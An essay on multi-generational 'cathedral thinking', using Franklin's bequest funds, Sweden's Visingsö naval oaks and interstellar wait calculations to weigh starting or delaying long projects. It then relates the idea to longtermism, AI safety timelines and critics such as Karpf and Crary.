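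For a journey to Barnard's Star, six light years away, Kennedy found that with growth of about 1.4 percent a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145 (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap*, 2020). This fits the rule if speed grows at half that rate, which it would if the 1.4 percent were growth in available energy, since doubling a ship's speed takes four times the energy. On these figures, a ship that left now would take roughly 12,000 years. If speeds grew by 4.7 percent a year instead, any trip shorter than about 21 years would be worth starting at once. Kennedy adds that growth may change, in which case the people who left early might have done better.

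This applies only partly to buildings. Unlike a ship's crew, who can't change engines on the way, builders can change tools partway through, as they did at the Sagrada Família. Starting early has a much smaller downside when a project can absorb improvements. The calculation also assumes that progress happens whether or not anybody sets out, but in Florence the half-built cathedral gave Brunelleschi a reason to work out how to build the dome. Waiting makes more sense when the early work fixes the design and the tools are improving fast, as they would be if AI soon transformed engineering.

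### Franklin's two hundred years

A founder who would rather wait can save money and let later generations, who will know more, decide how to spend it. Benjamin Franklin tried this in 1789, when he added a clause to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. "I wish to be useful even after my death," he wrote in the will (quoted in Billy Penn, 2023). Under the terms set out in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995), the cities were to lend the money at interest to young married artisans who were starting businesses. After a hundred years they would spend three-quarters of it on public improvements and let the rest grow for another century.

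Franklin predicted that each fund would reach £4,061,000, "if no unfortunate accident has prevented the operation", according to the text on ExplorePAHistory. That requires a return of 5 percent a year for two centuries. In dollars, he expected about $36 million from the two funds together. By Yenawine's figures they held $6.5 million in 1991, less than a fifth of the forecast, and a dollar bought far less by then than in Franklin's day. Billy Penn gives Boston's share as about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's as about $2 million. The funds had the same rules and starting sum, and Billy Penn attributes the gap to how the two cities managed the money.

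The funds survived for two centuries, but their original purpose lapsed because managers in both cities failed to keep lending to artisans. The money still paid for useful things. According to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*, it helped create the Institute, a science museum that opened in Philadelphia in 1934, and a second gift of $850,000 supported an expansion that included an IMAX theatre.

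It is hard to say whether Franklin should have spent the money at once. With 5 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of losing everything, a fund's expected value grows about 48-fold in a century, or roughly 4 percent a year. Loans to artisans in the 1790s might have done better if the artisans built businesses that trained and employed others, but no accounts show what such businesses would have been worth.

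### Oaks for a wooden navy

Saving doesn't work for everything, because money can't buy a mature oak that nobody planted. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *The Navy celebrates its 500th anniversary*, Sweden planted over 300,000 oaks in 1832 on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern, to supply timber for future warships. Jönköping Municipality explains that foresters planted spruce, larch and beech among the oaks to make them grow tall and straight. In 1975 the armed forces learned that the trees were ready, but navies had long since switched to steel.

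Keeping the project going for those 143 years was impressive, since a project with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year would last that long only about one time in four. The trees grew as the planners expected, but ships no longer needed the oak. Much of the value survived because oak has many uses, and people have turned the Visingsö timber into floors, interiors and whisky barrels. Denmark also planted oaks after the British seized its fleet in 1807. The International Oak Society reports that some have gone into a restored frigate, bridges near Copenhagen's opera house and 150 chairs, and that a French naval forest supplied beams for the new spire of Notre-Dame.

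That doesn't make Visingsö a good investment. Floors and barrels are worth having, but probably no one in 1832 would have tied up the land for so long to get them. The planners did at least choose something their successors could use for another purpose. A stockpile of finished hulls would have left the navy with much less of value.

### Rule by the dead

A project can last, succeed and still be unfair to the people who had to continue it. They did not choose the goal, they can't bargain with the founders, and they may have better uses for the money. It would be wrong for one town to make another pay for its cathedral, and it isn't obvious why one generation may do this to another a century later. The goal may also be a bad one, as Krznaric warned with the example of the Reich. The founders' contemporaries may object too, as at Reims, where the townspeople rebelled against the clergy.

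One reply is that each generation shapes its successors' choices whatever it does. If nobody had planted oaks on Visingsö in 1832, nobody in 1975 could have chosen to have 143-year-old oaks there. That is true, but it only justifies giving successors more options, not leaving them debts and duties.

A better reply is that founders can start a project and leave later people free to stop it. Suppose the next generation would give up 10 units of value to finish it, and the result will be worth either 15 or 5 to them, with even odds, depending on tastes and techniques that nobody can foresee. If they have to finish, they gain 5 or lose 5, which averages zero. If they may stop, they gain 5 or nothing, which averages 2.5.

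Successors who are free to stop are less likely to carry on, and the case for starting depends on their carrying on. Founders will therefore be tempted to write trusts that nobody can amend, or to build so that stopping becomes embarrassing, as it would have been in Florence with a great hole in the cathedral roof. Hauser and colleagues found one way around this in their game. Each group's vote bound all its members, but the next group voted afresh. The pools survived anyway, though the players only had to preserve a pool, not fund a building.

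Franklin compromised by controlling the money for two hundred years and then letting later people decide how to use it, leaving £1,061,000 of the expected Boston fund to the town's inhabitants. Two centuries is still a long time for one man's views on artisans to bind two cities, and the managers partly ignored him. The planters on Visingsö imposed much less on later generations. Any later government could have felled the trees early or sold the land, and the navy did not have to take the oaks when they were ready.

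## How the idea fits longtermism and AI safety

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue for a stronger form in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, claiming that in many situations an action's effect on the long-term future is the most important thing about it. They think this holds even if the long term starts a hundred years from now, which is also Krznaric's minimum.

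Greaves and her co-authors start by estimating how many people could live in the future. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. If ten billion people live in each century, that makes 10^17 people. Even if humanity has only a 0.1 percent chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. To this estimate they add the moral premise that suffering in a hundred years matters as much as the same suffering in ten. If someone could spare either one person from torture a decade from now or two people a century from now, they think it clear that he or she should spare the two.

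On these premises, a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of survival outweighs almost anything else. By one estimate, a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would cut the risk of an extinction-level strike this century from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, that reduction would save an expected 50 million lives, at $400 each.

People can apply cathedral thinking to any goal, whereas longtermism is a view about which goals matter most. A longtermist will take a quick method over a slow one if both work. The asteroid system would satisfy a longtermist, but it doesn't require cathedral thinking because engineers could build it within their own careers. A bishop who only wanted a taller nave than the next town's could be a cathedral thinker without being a longtermist.

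Still, the 100 trillion depends on many successors. If the asteroid risk stayed at one in a million every century, the chance of avoiding a strike for ten million centuries would be about 0.005 percent. That is less than a twentieth of the 0.1 percent used in the estimate, even without counting wars or plagues. The estimate makes sense only if there is some chance that later people push such risks much lower and keep them there. Deflecting one asteroid gives them the opportunity to deflect the next, so longtermists face continuation risk too, even when their own part of the work is quick.

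### Krznaric's different goal

Krznaric sounds like a longtermist when he talks about who has a political voice. In *Future generations are disenfranchised*, a 2020 interview, he compares future people's position to that of slaves and women in the past. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, the media scholar David Karpf quotes MacAskill calling future people "utterly disenfranchised."

Krznaric and the longtermists disagree about what to do for future people. Greaves and colleagues note that settling other solar systems would make the expected population far larger, whereas Krznaric wants people to live well within the limits of one planet. His example in *Lessons From History for a Better Future* (2024) is Edo, the city that became Tokyo. Around 1750 it had more than a million inhabitants and what he describes as a circular economy, which keeps materials in use instead of throwing them away.

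In *Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, the philosopher Rupert Read suggests that the wisest long-term course might be to deliberately reduce humanity's technological power. A society that did so would probably put less strain on its forests and climate, but it would also have more trouble deflecting an asteroid.

### AI safety has a deadline

AI safety is the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. The most extreme harms are existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. The payoff could last as long as humanity does. The building time depends partly on AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability.

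In 2021, Greaves and colleagues wrote that experts saw a real chance that AI would surpass human abilities across a wide range of domains this century. If such AI arrived in 2050, a safety researcher who is thirty now would be in her mid-fifties. She would probably live to see how her work turned out, and she may worry that such AI will arrive sooner than she wants.

Urgent technical AI safety work is more like London's sewers than Cologne cathedral, because people have to finish it fairly quickly but its benefits could last a very long time.

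This may be why writers on AI safety seldom use the cathedral comparison. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has a well-known scale for the difficulty of alignment that includes the steam engine and the Apollo programme. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 post, applies the scale and concludes that researchers will "very likely not" finish in time. Another post, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that even that level of difficulty would probably be fatal unless governments and AI developers take extinction more seriously.

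People who write about spaceflight do use the comparison. *The Cathedral and the Starship* (Centauri Dreams, 2020) calls it a frequent trope and quotes Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, who described the space programme's products as "today's cathedrals". *‘Build cathedrals’ with AI* (Catholic Standard, October 2026) applies the image to AI in its headline, but the talk it reports was about how Catholics should use AI and what they should ask of the companies that sell it. Cathedral thinking resembles AI safety mainly in structure, and outsiders are more likely to notice the resemblance than people in the field.

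AI safety differs from cathedral building in that some failures may be impossible to repair. Masons could rebuild the fallen vaults at Beauvais. Early steam engines often exploded, but people kept using them while engineers learned to make safer ones. If the more pessimistic safety researchers are right, a bad enough failure of advanced AI would leave nobody able to try again.

### Grandchildren who live differently

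In the talk *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019), Britain's Astronomer Royal, suggests that medieval people found it easier to plan for their descendants because the world around them changed slowly. They expected their children and grandchildren to live much as they did, with the same faith and culture. Modern people expect later generations to have unpredictably different lives and priorities, so governments don't trust any one picture of the future enough to commit to it. In *Deep Time*, an earlier Long Now Foundation essay, Rees observed that few people now plan more than two or three decades ahead.

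The medieval expectation was sometimes wrong. The Black Death overturned it in Siena, and the people who finished Cologne cathedral in the nineteenth century lived very differently from those who began it. But a founder can start a project because of a belief that later proves false.

Rees also mentions an exception to modern short-termism. Regulators require radioactive waste stores to prevent leaks for at least 10,000 years, although governments can't plan the rest of energy policy thirty years ahead. Planning so far ahead for waste is probably possible because the planners need to know so little about the people they are protecting. People in any century are likely to want drinking water free of radiation. It is similarly safe to guess that later people will want extinction prevented, and much riskier to guess what kind of churches they will like. Rees adds, however, that the dominant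 intelligences of a few centuries from now may have no emotional resonance with people today. That could weaken the motive to provide for them, since players in the experiment by Imada and colleagues gave up less for outsiders.

AI also makes planning harder because it could suddenly shorten work that looked certain to take generations. Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) discusses the idea that AI might compress a century of intellectual progress into a decade.

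If that happened, a research institute endowed for a hundred years might need a new purpose after ten, but an oak on Visingsö would grow no faster than it did in 1832. A founder who expects rapid progress in AI therefore has more reason to delay a project's thinking than the parts that have to grow, just as it can make sense to wait for a faster ship.

### Work that may take generations

Longtermists once planned for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before committing itself to a particular future. Torges recalls that MacAskill in 2018 imagined ten billion people debating for perhaps 10,000 years. That is far longer than Cologne Cathedral took to build. By 2026 some of the same thinkers expected superintelligent AI to make the process much shorter, and Torges has the impression that they seriously consider it could take only weeks or months.

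Torges thinks this confuses learning with changing one's values. AI can find facts and arguments very quickly. But suppose an AI system simulates a man's future and tells him that he would stop wanting revenge if he became wiser. He still wants revenge, because he hasn't had the experiences that would change him, and Torges argues that those happen on the timescale of a human life. The man could let the system decide for him, but he would still have to choose whether it should act on his present values or on the values he might come to hold.

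Torges accepts that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts, if there are any, so the argument depends partly on the old philosophical dispute over whether they exist. It is more persuasive about people's values than about their knowledge. If it is right, deciding what future to aim for is one of the few parts of the AI problem that could take longer than a lifetime.

Giving an AI system its values takes much less time than building a cathedral. A company can train a model in months, but Greaves and colleagues point out that AI systems might last indefinitely, because people can copy the code from one machine to another. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and a world run by powerful AI systems with bad values could be another.

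This is a reason to keep those values open to revision, as masons kept a cathedral's design open. Allowing revision is also risky, since a future dictator could use it as easily as a wiser generation could. Developers would have to settle who may make changes and how, which is as much a constitutional and legal problem as an engineering one.

According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, MacAskill's more recent agenda is for society to aim for "viatopia", a way station from which it could steer towards a truly good future. MacAskill distrusts plans for utopia because philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian. He compares his approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks fixed a process for deliberation without fixing the result.

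The convention's delegates wrote the constitution in under four months and left their successors to interpret and amend it. Viatopia also partly fits cathedral thinking, since its founders would see the institutions open but later people would do most of the work. Those people could change direction, which partly answers the objection about rule by the dead.

Some writers think AI safety as a whole is work that never ends. In a 2025 post that Longterm Wiki summarises, Stephen Casper argues that it is a permanent institutional challenge that calls for continual governance and adaptation. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* likens hoping to solve alignment once and for all to expecting a single paper to settle geopolitical stability. On this view, the closest medieval parallel is the fabric, with its permanent funds for upkeep. Laws, inspectors and public oversight of AI would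 need the same steady upkeep. The technical work would be no less urgent, just as clergy could leave a leaking roof for a year but not a vault that was about to fall.

### What the critics say

Karpf had already attacked the 10,000-year clock as a distraction from climate change, and in August 2022 he made the same criticism of longtermism. Danny Hillis, who proposed the clock, had also co-founded a company to speed up cancer research. When asked in 2011 how he could justify working on the clock, Hillis replied that it would matter more than cancer in the long run. Karpf thinks such reasoning leads to answers like this one. He argues that the date of a cancer cure won't matter in 500 years, because everyone the cure saved will have died anyway, but that it matters a great deal to people who have cancer now.

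Karpf would give people less weight the further in the future they live. MacAskill argues that someone who leaves broken glass on a hiking trail does the same harm whether a child steps on it next week or next century. Karpf answers that over a century many other people could have picked up the glass, so the responsibility gradually passes from the hiker to society.

The point about litter is a good one, and it covers most of what one generation leaves to another, but not extinction, which leaves nobody to clean up. Steady discounting also has implications that are hard to accept. At only 1 percent a year, one death today counts for more than 140 deaths 500 years from now, and a government that believed this would have little reason to keep its nuclear waste sealed. Karpf's other main argument, that general AI was nowhere close and might never exist, looks much weaker now. His complaint about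 Hillis is stronger, but it counts more against the clock than against longtermism, because a longtermist would want to know which catastrophe the clock makes less likely.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that longtermists let the number of possible future people outweigh the suffering of people alive now. She says they treat climate change as less pressing because some humans would probably survive it, even though it already harms poor, racialised and Indigenous communities most. She also argues that they can't detect injustice by calculating from no particular standpoint, because people understand injustice only through its history. As a result, in her view, they don't challenge the economic system that makes their donors rich.

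The sums in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* give Crary some grounds for worry. In one example, donating £10,000 to reduce the risk from AI does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the best health charities save about four for the same money. A donor who fully believed those figures would never give to the health charities. This is a serious problem for strong longtermism, but people can care about the future without accepting that view. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* rejects it and still treats existential risk as important, and *Article on polarisation against longtermism* replies to critics on the left that concern for future generations doesn't require utilitarianism. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, including the people Crary wants to protect.

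Her point about method is harder to answer. If we judged Reims cathedral by adding up the pleasure it gave visitors over eight centuries, we would leave out the citizens whom the clergy humiliated to get their money. A careful longtermist could include them, but would first have to know the history and think it relevant.

Some sceptics who share the longtermists' concern for the future ask a more practical question about what longtermism has added. They want an example of a promising new project that somebody could start soon and that nobody would pursue just to benefit people alive today. Work on extinction risk doesn't qualify as new, because the philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom had made the case for it by 1984 and 2002 respectively, and the word "longtermism" dates only from 2017. Economic growth and moral progress are old causes with plenty of present benefits, and there is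 no need to start settling space soon.

The sceptics are largely right about novelty, but a theory of priorities can matter by changing what people fund, even if nothing in it is new. The table reworks two calculations from Greaves and colleagues, first with their figure of 100 trillion future people and then with only the eight billion people now alive. It assumes an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

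| Spending | Assumed cut in risk | Cost per life, counting future people | Cost per life, counting only the living |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion on asteroid deflection | 1 in 2 million | $400 | $5 million |
| £1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | £1 | £12,500 |

American regulators commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million. By that standard, the government should buy the asteroid system even if only people alive today count. But a donor who can save a life for about £2,500 through a health charity should fund neither project unless future people count too.

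For AI, the answer depends heavily on how much the spending is assumed to reduce the risk, which is much harder to estimate than the chance of an asteroid strike. If £1 billion reduced the risk by one in 10,000, the cost would fall to £1,250 per living person saved. AI safety would then be more cost-effective than the health charity, even without counting future generations.
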